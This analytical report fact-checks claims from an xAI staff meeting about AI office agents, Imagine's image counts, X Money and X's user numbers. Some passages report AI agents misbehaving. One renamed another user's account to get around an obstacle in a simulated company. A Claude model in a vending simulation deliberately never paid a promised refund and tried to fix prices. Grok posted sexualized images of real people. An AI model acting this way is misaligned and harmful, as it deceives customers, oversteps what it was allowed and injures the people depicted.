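Emulating a whole company is harder than automating a single task because errors compound. Suppose an agent completes each task 90% of the time and a product depends on 50 tasks in a row. If nobody catches the failures, all 50 tasks succeed about once in 200 attempts. Human companies survive many errors because colleagues, customers and auditors often catch them, so an emulated company would have to reproduce the checking as well as the work.

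### From xAI to Tesla

Macrohard was already in trouble when Musk praised it. Two of its leaders left in February, before Pohlen's 16-day tenure, according to Briefly's *XAI's Macrohard project stalls*, a summary of a Business Insider report. The project had problems with scaling, Musk criticized its progress, and nearly two dozen engineers left it or moved to other teams. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that xAI had reportedly put the project on "pause" by mid-March, and attributed the stall to the loss of talent.

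Tesla had meanwhile been developing its own computer-use agent, Digital Optimus, named after its humanoid robot. In *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters*, Molla writes that xAI trained Macrohard on screenshots, whereas Tesla's agent reportedly took in information continuously, as the company's driving software does. Pohlen, however, had called Macrohard real-time. The comparison with driving makes sense because the driving software turns camera images into steering, much as the agent turns screen images into mouse movements.

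On 11 March Musk announced that Digital Optimus and Macrohard were the same joint project of Tesla and xAI. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) reported that a Tesla model would process the last five seconds of screen video and keyboard and mouse actions, while Grok acted as the "master conductor/navigator". Musk compared the Tesla model to fast, instinctive thinking and Grok to slow reasoning. The Tesla model would run on the company's AI4 chip, which he priced at $650, and Grok would run on Nvidia hardware in the cloud.

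Dividing the work this way is sensible. An agent that captured its screen five times a second would produce 144,000 images in an eight-hour day, and sending them all to a large model would be slow and expensive. A small model could detect when a page finishes loading and leave Grok to decide whether to pay an invoice. But the design does little to prevent failures caused by Grok misinterpreting the invoice.

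It also raised the question of who owned the project. In September 2024 Musk had written that Tesla had "no need to license anything from xAI", and Tesla shareholders were suing him for founding xAI outside Tesla. Electrek argued that a joint product that relied on xAI's Grok strengthened the shareholders' case. Two months later, in the May filing for its share sale, SpaceX disclosed that the companies still had not agreed on financial terms or intellectual property rights and that Macrohard was in the "very early stages", according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026).

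Lawyers write such filings to warn investors of what might go wrong, so cautious wording is weak evidence of trouble. The lack of an agreement is better evidence, because two companies close to selling a joint product would normally have settled who gets the money. The stated aim had also narrowed. In February Musk spoke of emulating any company whose output is digital, but the glossary in SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the filing, describes a platform that would help people operate computers and create "a fully AI-operated software company".

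Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories, wrote in its blog post *Tesla's Digital Optimus* that users were expected to get the agent around September 2026. There was no sign of a release by early December.

### Grok Bot

SpaceXAI did launch an office agent that summer, under the name Grok Bot. The beta came out on 12 August, two days after the deadline implied by Musk's comparison with Imagine. According to eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026), it logs into workplace programs, keeps working on a cloud computer, and reports back when it has finished or needs approval. At first, only subscribers to certain expensive plans could use it.

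Users can run several bots at once under a manager or let them coordinate in a group, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. This looks like a modest version of the Macrohard plan, though there is no public evidence that it grew out of that team's work. SpaceX says it uses the bots itself for sales, marketing and expenses. The glowing early reviews that Constellation Research mentions came from people to whom SpaceX had given early access.

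In October Musk said Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno as well as Grok, choosing "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). This is good for customers, who want the task done and don't much care which model does it, but it makes part of SpaceX's digital workforce dependent on Anthropic, one of its main rivals.

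### How well agents work

AI agents have become much better at using computers. OSWorld, a test that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, has 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as browsers and spreadsheets, and a script checks each result. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. Claude Opus 4.6, a rival model released before the meeting, scored about 73% on a revised version, roughly matching the human score on the original. Pohlen nonetheless told staff that computer use was one of the last areas where AI was "significantly worse than humans".

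But OSWorld's tasks are short, and its human score comes from students, not experts in each program. If a typical task takes 15 steps, a 73% success rate means the agent gets through about 98% of steps without a lasting error. At that rate it would complete only 12% of 100-step tasks. Newer models are certainly better, but a high score on short tasks is weak evidence that they could handle a month of bookkeeping.

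Xu and colleagues tested something closer to Macrohard in *TheAgentCompany*, a simulated software company with 175 tasks and AI-played colleagues whom the agent could message. In the 2025 version, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks. One agent couldn't find the person it needed in the company's chat program, so it changed another user's name to that person's. The models of late 2026 would almost certainly complete far more of the tasks, but they may also be better at finding shortcuts that nobody wanted, like the renaming.

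AI agents have had similar problems running small businesses in experiments. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It gave out discounts, sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop's funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800.

By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could turn $500 into an average of about $8,000 over a simulated year of running a vending machine. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its balance. In some runs it promised a customer a refund and deliberately never paid it, and it tried to fix prices with competing AI-run machines. Opus 4.6 was a much better trader than the earlier model, but if the customers had been real, its owner would have faced complaints and perhaps prosecution.

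Two plans from the summer of 2026 involved real companies. Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders first tested their system on the computer game RollerCoaster Tycoon, wanted to buy a small online business for up to $1 million and let AI run much of it, including pricing, marketing and finance. Gil (2026), in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*, reports that people would step back gradually. SpaceXAI announced that three employees would build a company on a livestream over three days in September, with Grok Bot as their only worker, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX AI team to build a company live* (2026). Even a complete success would have shown only that three people and an AI can start a company quickly, because finding out whether customers stay takes much longer.

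### The tenfold forecast

A member of the Grok team predicted at the meeting that the amount of work "all knowledge workers" could produce would increase tenfold within "a few months". This forecast was bolder than Musk's because its deadline was shorter.

The work AI doesn't do limits how much it can raise output, just as it limits the speed of xAI's own research. If AI did 80% of someone's job instantly and the rest took as long as before, output would rise only fivefold. The remaining fifth would include meetings, decisions and checking the AI's work, and checking may take longer as the AI produces more.

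A change this large would also be obvious. If knowledge workers produce a third of an economy's output and each produces ten times as much, the whole economy becomes four times as large. Nothing close to that had happened by December. The speaker may have been thinking of particular tasks, such as making a slide deck, where a tenfold gain is plausible. He may also have meant what workers could produce if they all used the best tools, but the same limit would still apply.

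### Can office work be copied into a company?

Musk is right that a company's digital output doesn't require human hands. If agents could do every task at a software company as well as its staff, they could write a similar product and sell it. They wouldn't need to copy the original company exactly, since new companies compete with established ones all the time.

But much of a company's value comes from things other than the work its employees do on their screens. Microsoft, whose name Macrohard parodies, has long contracts with businesses that trust it to fix security faults and keep their data safe. It also runs enormous data centers. An emulated Microsoft would start without those contracts or that reputation, and would have to rent or build its own data centers.

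Private knowledge is another obstacle. Employees know which customer always pays late and why the company abandoned a design five years ago, but often nobody has written this down. An agent could learn some of it by watching people work or reading their messages, but a newcomer that sees only a rival's finished product could not. The same problem applies to designing rocket engines with AI, because the test results belong to whoever ran the tests.

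Liability is another problem. An AI can't go to court or lose a professional license, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. Few owners would accept that responsibility for agents they don't supervise, especially after seeing how Claude treated its simulated customers. They could buy insurance or require human approval for large decisions, as Grok Bot does for some tasks. But each approval makes the company a little less automated, and an owner who has to approve hundreds of decisions a day will soon stop reading them.

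Skyfall would avoid several of these obstacles by buying a business that already has paying customers. SpaceX did much the same with Cursor on a far larger scale. It would have had little reason to pay $60 billion for the company if agents could have reproduced it by copying its office work.

The strongest argument for Musk's view is that these obstacles would only delay AI-run companies. Such a company could build up its own contracts and reputation over several years, and low prices would help it win customers. But its rivals could use similar agents, and competition would push prices down toward the cost of running them. Customers might then enjoy something like the prosperity Musk described, while the AI-run companies would be worth far less than the ones they copied.

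## What do the image and video figures show?

The figures show that people made an enormous number of images and videos with Imagine, probably more images than Google's Gemini app produced. They don't support xAI's claim to have made six times as many images as Google, and nobody at the meeting gave evidence that xAI made more than all its competitors combined. Nine months later, SpaceX laid off most of the team that had built Imagine.

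### What xAI claimed

In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, a member of the Imagine team said that users were making close to 50 million videos a day and had made 6 billion images in the past 30 days. To the best of the team's knowledge, this was more videos than "every other provider combined". Musk made the same claim about images and videos together, first as something he thought was true "based on the last numbers I saw", and 13 minutes later as a fact. AI companies rarely publish such figures, so xAI must have guessed at most of its competitors' output.

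The team also said Imagine had topped many leaderboards after starting "pretty much from scratch" six months earlier. Video leaderboards usually rank models by people's preferences, so first place on one would be better evidence of quality than any count of videos. However, the speaker didn't name the leaderboards.

xAI did not start from nothing, either. It had released an image generator called Aurora in December 2024 and bought Hotshot, a video generation start-up, in March 2025. By August 2025, six months before the meeting, it was already offering a "Spicy Mode" designed to produce sexual content, as TechSpot noted. Musk also described xAI's earlier position as "very weak", which is closer to the truth. Going from very weak to first place in six months would still be fast.

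### The comparison with Google

The speaker said Google had recently reported 1 billion images made in 30 days with Nano Banana, the nickname of its image models. "So we're six times that," he concluded. He was wrong about both the period and the product.

According to Li's *The Gemini app has generated 1 billion Nano Banana Pro images*, Google's figure was for Nano Banana Pro, the more capable of its two models at the time. Android Central's *Google's Nano Banana Pro hits key milestone* reports that the model had been available for 53 days. The table converts the figures to daily rates and adds a later Gemini figure from 9to5Google (2026).

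| What the company counted | Images | Period | Images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine, to February 2026 | 6 billion | 30 days | 200 million |
| Nano Banana Pro in the Gemini app, to January 2026 | 1 billion | 53 days | 19 million |
| All images in Gemini, August 2026 | – | – | over 150 million |

Adjusting for the different periods helps xAI, since its 200 million a day is almost 11 times Google's 19 million, but adjusting for the different products counted probably helps Google by much more. Free Gemini users could make only three images a day with Nano Banana Pro, then up to 100 a day with the ordinary Nano Banana, which *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026) describes as an earlier and separate model. Google's billion left out images made with the ordinary model, and apparently also those made with Nano Banana Pro in other Google products, such as Slides. xAI seems to have counted everything,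 including what people made inside X.

The August figure is a fairer comparison, though it came six months later. Gemini presumably made fewer images in February, when it had fewer users, so Imagine was probably ahead of it. If so, Imagine's lead was between 1.3 and 11 times. That range includes sixfold, but at the low end, Gemini and one or two other competitors together would have made at least as many images as Imagine.

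### What a count of outputs leaves out

If xAI really made more images than everyone else combined, it did so with a small fraction of the users of its largest competitor, ChatGPT. SpaceX disclosed in its share sale filing that Grok's AI features had 89 million monthly users in December 2025 and 117 million in March 2026. ChatGPT had more than 900 million users a week, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

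Six billion images a month is 50 to 70 for each person who used Grok's AI features, including those who only asked it questions. A minority of heavy users probably made most of the images. A service can also count 12 images when it offers 12 versions of a picture and the user keeps one. X users could press on any picture in the app and have Imagine edit or animate it, which makes it easy to produce videos that no one watches more than once.

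The count also doesn't show whether Imagine made money. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of almost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but the filing's summary gives no separate figures for Imagine. Videos are expensive to generate, so a high count can increase losses if few users pay. Generating 50 million videos a day would cost about $180 million a year if each cost one cent, or $1.8 billion if each cost ten cents.

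Output apparently kept growing after the meeting. *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unofficial web digest of the filing, puts monthly output at more than 2 billion videos and about 10 billion images. That would be roughly 67 million videos and 330 million images a day.

### The sexualized images

Nobody in the transcript of the meeting mentions the previous month's scandal over Grok's images. But a press report republished by BusinessGhana said that the 6 billion images were hard to separate from a flood of deepfake pornography on X "during that same period", and cited an estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images in nine days.

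The estimate comes from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Users then flooded Grok's X account with requests to undress people, including children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

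To estimate how many were sexual, the journalists ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images. One identified pictures of women, and the other classified those pictures as sexual or not. The journalists then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of the images most likely contained sexualized imagery of women, and 41% of 4.4 million is about 1.8 million. The estimate, which they call conservative, leaves out men. It also doesn't establish whether each woman pictured was real or had consented.

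The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that Musk once sued unsuccessfully, made a broader estimate from a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days. It classified 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the resulting total at about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,338 likely of children.

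The second total is based on only 101 images in the sample, so the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. The 3 million figure depends more on the definition, because the group counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include some harmless beach pictures.

A third analysis, reported in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, supports the general scale. It found that Grok made as many as 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in late December, or about 160,000 a day at most. The Times estimate averages 200,000 a day for the period that followed.

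BusinessGhana's article was wrong about the period. The 30 days before the meeting began around 11 January, after the nine days had ended, so the 6 billion images probably include none of the 1.8 million estimated by the Times. At 200 million images a day, Imagine would make 1.8 billion in nine days, 1,000 times that estimate.

But the sexual share of Imagine's images may be higher than one in a thousand, because the Times and the Center examined only what Grok posted publicly on X. Conger and colleagues found that this account produced nearly 600,000 images a day at its peak. That is 0.3% of Imagine's claimed daily output. People made almost all the rest in private, and no outsider has counted how many of those images were sexual. xAI could have given a figure but didn't, so the 6 billion total doesn't show how many people wanted Imagine for ordinary purposes.

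### Restrictions and investigations

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image-making on the network to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues reported that Grok then mostly refused to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the app reportedly still undressed real people after the second restriction.

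X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. TechSpot reported that a spokesperson told the press that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This puts the responsibility on users, although Grok made and posted the pictures.

Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. His statement and the Center's estimate could both be true, because the Center also counted images of children in underwear or swimwear. But his statement is a weak defense, since many people would also consider a picture of a child edited into underwear abusive.

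By early January, countries including France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating. Ireland's data protection authority opened an inquiry in February. According to Satter, Wang and Dastin, the investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California were still going on in late April, and Musk had ignored a summons in France.

The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX warned investors it could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries, though it was unclear whether that meant all of SpaceX or only xAI. SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible losses from lawsuits, including some over Grok's images.

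### Videos of 10 to 20 minutes

Another member of the Imagine team predicted that by the end of the year xAI would "likely" have models that could make 10- or 20-minute videos "in one shot without any intervention". His name appears in the transcript as "Hatin", so he was probably Haotian Liu, who left the company about a month later.

That was a very large step from what existed. In early 2026, Imagine made clips of up to about 10 seconds, Google's Veo 3.1 made 8 seconds at a time, and OpenAI's Sora 2 made up to 25 seconds for some paying users. Veo users could extend a clip piece by piece, but only to a couple of minutes.

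Most video generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps until a picture appears. The model works on all the frames of a clip together so that they match, and in a common design it compares every small patch of the video with every other patch. A 10-minute video has 60 times as many patches as a 10-second one, so it needs 60 × 60 = 3,600 times as many comparisons. A 20-minute video needs 14,400 times as many. The computer also has to hold far more of the video in memory.

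Engineers can avoid most of this computation by generating a long video in pieces, each continuing from the last few frames of the previous one. The computation then grows in proportion to the video's length. But the model no longer has access to the beginning. If a woman puts a blue mug on a table in the first minute and the camera returns to the table in the eighth, the mug may be green or missing. Small errors also build up because each piece copies the flaws of the last, and a character's face can slowly turn into someone else's.

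The speaker said that "our model, our agents" would do the work, which allows for an easier way to meet the forecast. From a single request, an agent could write a script, make reference pictures of each character, generate a hundred six-second shots, redo the bad ones and edit the rest together. This suits the technology because most films consist of short shots. The reference pictures would help keep faces the same, though the agent would still have to notice the green mug.

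Longer videos would also lower the daily count. With the computing power for 50 million 10-second clips, Imagine could make at most about 830,000 videos of 10 minutes, even if the computing power needed grew only in proportion to length.

By early December, there was no public sign that Imagine could make a 10-minute video by either method, and it had lost most of the people who might have built that capability.

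### The November layoffs

Over about a week in November 2026, SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people who worked on Imagine. The Information, citing people familiar with the situation, described this as most of the team. A few employees stayed to keep the product running, and it remained open to users.

The Chinese technology news site TMTPost cites unnamed insiders in *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, who said the company cut the Grok Imagine video team to concentrate its resources on AI coding tools and Grok Bot. In February, Musk had expected coding to repeat Imagine's rise.

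The choice makes commercial sense, since businesses pay for coding tools and office agents, and SpaceX had recently bought Cursor. Imagine was expensive to run and had led to investigations in several countries, though reports of the layoffs don't cite the scandal as a reason. SpaceX could also use other companies' image models, as it planned to do in Grok Bot with Midjourney, a competitor that Imagine had supposedly outproduced.

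## Did X Money arrive on time, and did it bring more people to X?

X Money reached its first outside testers on time, but its first ordinary customers got it about three months late. By early December 2026, there was no sign of it outside the United States. There is also no evidence that it brought many people to X. It could hardly have done so at first, because X offered it only to people who already paid for X.

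### Three stages

Musk told staff that X Money, X's payment service, was "live in closed beta within the company". He promised in *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* that a limited external beta would follow "in the next month or two", and then a worldwide launch to all X users. He wanted X Money to become "the central source of all monetary transactions".

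The staff trial had already begun before the meeting. SpaceX's filing for its share sale supports this, dating the start of the beta to November 2025, as Social Media Today noted.

Musk kept his promise of an external beta. In early March, less than a month after the meeting, X began inviting outsiders, some of them through a charity auction held by the actor William Shatner.

The public launch was late. In March Musk announced that early public access would begin in April, according to a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026). But the May filing still mentioned only a beta, and X did not launch the service until 27 July. At launch, it was open only to US subscribers to Premium and Premium+, the paid versions of X.

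News reports disagree about how open the launch was. Hall (2026), in *X Money officially launches in the US with Apple Wallet support*, wrote that the service had moved beyond its invite-only beta. A day later, ABC News' *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that people still needed an invitation. Perhaps X had made all paying members eligible but was letting them in gradually, which would also fit the "limited" rollout described by Washenko (2026) in *X Money Begins Limited US Rollout*. Morgan (2026), in *Elon Musk Launches X Money for US Premium, Premium+ with 6% Yield*, mentions limits in New York and Massachusetts, but this detail is less certain because the Associated Press story does not include it.

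The worldwide launch had not begun by late October. X was still rolling the service out to selected US residents aged 18 or over, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says X Plans $1 Payments Through a Long Press on Like* (2026). The article lists conditions such as a US phone number and an account in good standing, but not a paid subscription, so X may have dropped that requirement by then. Musk didn't miss a deadline, since he never gave a date for the worldwide launch, but people who heard him in February would have expected it within months.

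### Why a worldwide launch is slow

X generally needs a financial license to hold money for someone in Kenya, though it doesn't need one to show them a post. Governments regulate payment companies because customers can lose their savings if a company fails, and because criminals use payment services to move money. Each country has its own rules about how a company must protect customers' money, check their identities and report suspicious transfers. Expanding within the European Union is somewhat easier, because a company with an electronic money license from one member country can operate in the others.

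Besides a license, X would need a local bank or a connection to the local payment system, support for the local currency, and staff who can handle fraud complaints in the local language. Its American bank and licenses would be of little help.

Even a hugely popular app like WhatsApp can wait years for regulators to fully approve its payment service. WhatsApp began testing payments in India in 2018. Regulators let it launch there in 2020 but capped the number of users until the end of 2024. In Brazil, the central bank suspended WhatsApp's payments about a week after they started. Musk's timetable was unrealistic for a payment service in well over a hundred countries.

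### How X Money works

X Money puts X's name on technology and banking services from Cross River Bank, a small bank in New Jersey. X Money is not a bank itself. New financial companies often work this way because setting up a bank takes a lot of time and money.

Suppose Anna wants to send Ben $20:

1. Anna moves money into X Money, and Cross River holds it. The X app shows her the balance.
2. She opens the Money tab in X, chooses Ben and confirms the payment.
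3. If Ben also uses X Money, the $20 usually reaches him at once and free of charge. The bank only has to change its records, since the money stays where it is.
4. If Ben hasn't joined, he typically has 14 days to claim the payment before it expires.
5. Ben can then spend the money with an X-branded Visa debit card or withdraw it from a cash machine.

When Ben pays for lunch, the restaurant's bank sends a request through Visa's network to Cross River, which checks his balance and approves the payment. Visa doesn't hold the money. The restaurant pays a fee, part of which goes to Cross River. Card companies usually pay for cashback out of these fees, but US debit card fees are normally well below the 3% that X Money gives back on eligible purchases, so X or Cross River is probably losing money on those purchases.

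X also has 40 state money transmitter licenses, according to the Senate Banking Committee letter. Nearly every US state requires a license from companies that transfer money between people. The state checks the company's owners and finances, and normally requires a bond that can repay customers if the company doesn't. The figure of 40 comes from an article published in January 2025, so X may have obtained more since. If X still lacked a few licenses when X Money launched, that could explain the reported limits in New York and Massachusetts.

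Anna can't reverse a completed transfer, so someone who impersonates Ben on X only has to fool her once. Many payment apps work this way, which makes them attractive to scammers.

### What deposit insurance covers

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, insures each depositor for up to $250,000 if a bank fails, but it would not pay out if X failed. Anna has insurance only because her money is at Cross River. If X holds the money there on its customers' behalf, the records also have to show exactly how much belongs to each customer. This kind of coverage is called pass-through insurance.

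Bad records can harm customers as much as a bank failure can. Synapse, a company that connected financial apps to banks and tracked their customers' money, went bankrupt in 2024. Its records did not match the banks' records, and more than 100,000 people lost access to their savings. The FDIC could not compensate them because none of the banks had failed.

The $250,000 insurance limit applies to the total a person has at Cross River in the same kind of account, including money held through other apps. A customer with $200,000 in X Money and $100,000 at Cross River through another app would have $50,000 uninsured. Few people will exceed the limit, but the 6% interest rate gives wealthy customers a good reason to move a lot of money into X Money.

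### What 6% interest costs

To earn 6%, a customer has to deposit at least $1,000 and subscribe to Premium, which costs at least $8 a month. In March the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was aiming for an overnight interest rate of 3.5% to 3.75%, which is roughly what a bank can earn without taking risks. At 3.6%, the sums for a deposit of $1,000 over a year are:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest the customer receives at 6% | $60 |
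| Interest the bank can earn at 3.6% | $36 |
| Shortfall | $24 |
| Price of a Premium subscription | $96 |

So the subscription easily covers the shortfall on $1,000. The shortfall equals the $96 subscription at $4,000 ($96 / 0.024) and exceeds it on larger balances. A million customers with $10,000 each would cost $240 million a year in extra interest and pay $96 million in subscriptions, which many of them would have paid anyway.

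The Associated Press calculated that a customer needs $1,600 earning 6% to recover the $96 price of Premium. That is right if the money would otherwise earn nothing. But someone who could get 3.6% elsewhere gains only an extra 2.4%, and would need $4,000 for the extra interest to cover the price.

X most likely regards the high rate as a marketing expense. Banks and payment apps often pay new customers to join, and X can lower the rate once it has enough customers. Knowing what its customers buy could also help X sell advertising. There is no direct evidence that X uses purchase data this way, but a US senator asked about it before the launch.

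### Senator Warren's questions

On 14 April Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Musk about the launch he had announced for that month. She asked him 13 questions and gave him a week to answer.

Warren asked when X Money would launch, what it would offer, how it would pay for 6% interest, and whether it would monitor customers' transactions and make money from the data. She asked how X would tell customers that deposit insurance does not protect them if X Money itself fails. She also asked about scams, payments for child abuse images, and fundraising by people under US sanctions. She cited reports that X had let sanctioned people, including members of Hezbollah and the Houthis, buy its blue check mark, and that some of them had raised money on X.

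Warren also asked about Cross River. The FDIC had taken action against the bank in 2018 for unfair and deceptive practices, and again in 2023 for unsafe practices related to fair lending. Both cases are serious, but as she describes them, neither involved missing deposits.

Warren's remaining questions were about Musk's influence on the rules. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted a rule that would have let it supervise large payment apps, but Congress repealed it in 2025. Early in 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Musk led, entered the CFPB's headquarters, and Musk posted "CFPB RIP". Warren asked whether Musk's staff had seen the bureau's confidential information about X Money's competitors. She also asked whether he had lobbied for an exception in a 2025 law that makes it easier for private companies such as X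 to issue a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep a constant value in dollars.

Warren is a political opponent of Musk's and helped create the CFPB, so her letter is not neutral. It offers no evidence that his staff looked at competitors' files. But the question is reasonable, because Musk had been given power over the agency that policed a market he was about to enter.

It is unclear whether Musk replied. As a member of the minority, Warren could not compel him to answer. The launch in July settled some of her questions, including those about the date, the interest rate and the choice of bank. The Associated Press story about the launch doesn't mention a stablecoin. Only Musk and X could have answered her questions about customers' data and the CFPB.

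### X Chat

Musk also promised a separate app for X Chat, the messaging system inside X, "in the next few months". It would have group video calls and desktop sharing, and people could use it without opening X. X would publish the source code, and there would be "no hooks for advertising". (The transcript has "Grok Chat" here, almost certainly a mishearing.)

X began testing X Chat in mid-2025 and released it more widely that November, with calls, disappearing messages and a way to block screenshots. Musk told staff that it had replaced Twitter's "unencrypted" direct messages. That is roughly true, although paying users had been able to encrypt some messages since 2023.

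He called X Chat "fully encrypted". With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the recipient has the key to unscramble it, so the company carrying the message can't read it. How well this works depends largely on who can get the keys.

X chose to store users' keys on its own servers, protected by a four-digit PIN, so that people can read their messages on a new phone. Signal keeps its message keys on users' devices. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, which a computer could try almost instantly, so the system is safe only if something reliably stops anyone, including X's staff, from guessing too often. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out this weakness in June 2025. He also noted that X Chat lacked forward secrecy, which keeps old messages safe if someone later steals a key. X acknowledged at the time that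 a malicious insider, or X itself under a legal order, could compromise a conversation.

"Fully encrypted" was too strong a description of X Chat's 2025 design, which protected messages much better from network eavesdroppers than from X itself. X may have fixed some of this since.

Publishing the code would let outside experts look for mistakes and backdoors, but they would also have to confirm that the app people download matches the published code and that X's servers really limit the number of guesses. X has a mixed record on such promises. It published much of its recommendation algorithm in 2023, rarely updated the public version for about two years, and released a new one only weeks before the meeting.

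It is unclear how far X kept its promises about the chat app and its code. A separate app would also have fit poorly with the plan in SpaceX's filing to combine messaging, payments and banking "within one consumer app experience". A combined app and a separate chat app can coexist, as Facebook and Messenger do. But people who use only the chat app never see posts on X, so it would do less to revive the social network than it would need to for Musk's argument at the meeting to hold.

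### A billion dollars in subscriptions

Nikita Bier, who presented for X, told staff that subscriptions had "just crossed a billion dollars in ARR". ARR, or annual recurring revenue, is an estimate of what current subscribers would pay over a year if they all stayed at their current rate. X had run a big promotion over the holidays, so some of those subscribers may have left after a month or two.

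The figure of a billion dollars a year is plausible if it includes Grok. According to SpaceX's filing, X and Grok together had about 6.3 million paying subscribers in the spring. Of these, 4.4 million had X Premium or Premium+, and 1.9 million had a version of SuperGrok, the chatbot's paid service. They would have to pay an average of about $13 a month to bring in a billion dollars a year. X's subscribers alone would have to pay about $19. Premium starts at $8, so that would require many people on the expensive plan or a lot of money from companies that pay for verified accounts.

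X and xAI together took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, which is also consistent with a billion dollars a year, or $250 million a quarter. Advertising would add another $450 million if it continued at the 2025 rate of $1.8 billion a year. The remaining $100 million or so would come from everything else, such as selling access to Grok's models and X's data.

The $818 million is about a third less than Twitter alone once made in a quarter, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Twitter had revenue of $4.4 billion in 2022, about 90% of it from advertising, so X's 2025 advertising sales were less than half of Twitter's in 2022. Subscriptions have replaced only part of the lost advertising revenue, which helps to explain why Musk wanted X to earn money from payments.

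### Installs, monthly users and daily users

Musk and Bier both said at the meeting that X reached more than a billion people. Musk explained that this was the number of people who had the app installed, and that about 600 million used it in an average month. Most of the others came only "when there's some major world event". He expected "well over a billion daily active users" once X had messaging, Grok and X Money.

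An app's installs, monthly users and daily users can differ widely, and installs can double without adding any daily users. Suppose 200 people have an app, 30 of them open it every day, 70 open it on one day a month and the rest never open it. The app has 200 installs and 100 monthly users, but only about 32 daily users, because two or three of the monthly visitors open it on a typical day.

The table sets Musk's figures beside those in SpaceX's filing. The number of accounts comes from *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026).

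| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Well over 1 billion | People with X installed, according to Musk |
| 1.3 billion | Accounts active on X or Grok in the year to March 2026 |
| About 600 million | X's monthly users, according to Musk |
| About 550 million | Monthly users of X and Grok combined, March 2026 |
| Well over 1 billion | Daily users Musk expects in future |

SpaceX warns that the 1.3 billion accounts may include bots and fake accounts, and one person can have several, so the figure is not a count of people. Still, it supports Musk's point that many more people visit X in a year than in a month.

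His figure of 600 million looks too high. Social Media Today compared it with the 550 million in the filing and noted that X had been claiming 600 million for two years. The actual gap is wider, because the 550 million also includes people who use only Grok. Subtracting the 117 million who used Grok's AI features that month leaves 433 million who must have been on X. So X had between 433 million and 550 million monthly users, depending on how many of the Grok users also visited X.

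In Musk's defense, he may have included visitors without an account, while SpaceX counts only registered users. Lawyers also check the numbers in a stock market filing more carefully than those in a speech.

The combined figure rose from 520 million in December to 550 million in March, or almost 6% in three months, though Grok may account for part of the increase. Bier told staff that January had been X's biggest month ever for engagement and that new users were spending 55% more time in the app each day than six months earlier. He also said that first-time downloads were "up over 50% every month". He was presumably comparing each month with the same month a year before, because growth of 50% from one month to the next would make downloads about 130 times as large in a year.

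However, posting appears to have fallen. The filing reports about 350 million posts a day, compared with the 500 million that X reported in 2023. The two companies may define posts differently, but SpaceX's definition is broad and includes posts by AI and people's exchanges with Grok. People may have spent more time reading and watching, which could raise engagement even as posting fell.

### Could X reach a billion a day?

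In mid-2022, in its last quarterly report before Musk bought the company, Twitter counted about 238 million daily users to whom it could show ads. If X is still near that level, it needs more than four times as many to reach a billion.

At the end of 2022, about two-thirds of Facebook's monthly users came every day, 2 billion out of 3 billion. Even if X raised its share to that level, it would need 1.5 billion monthly users to have a billion daily ones. Growing by 6% a quarter from 550 million, X would take more than four years to get there. Musk gave no date for his prediction, so it hasn't failed. But he put installs at well over a billion, so almost everyone who already has the app would have to start opening it daily, unless X also attracted a great many new people.

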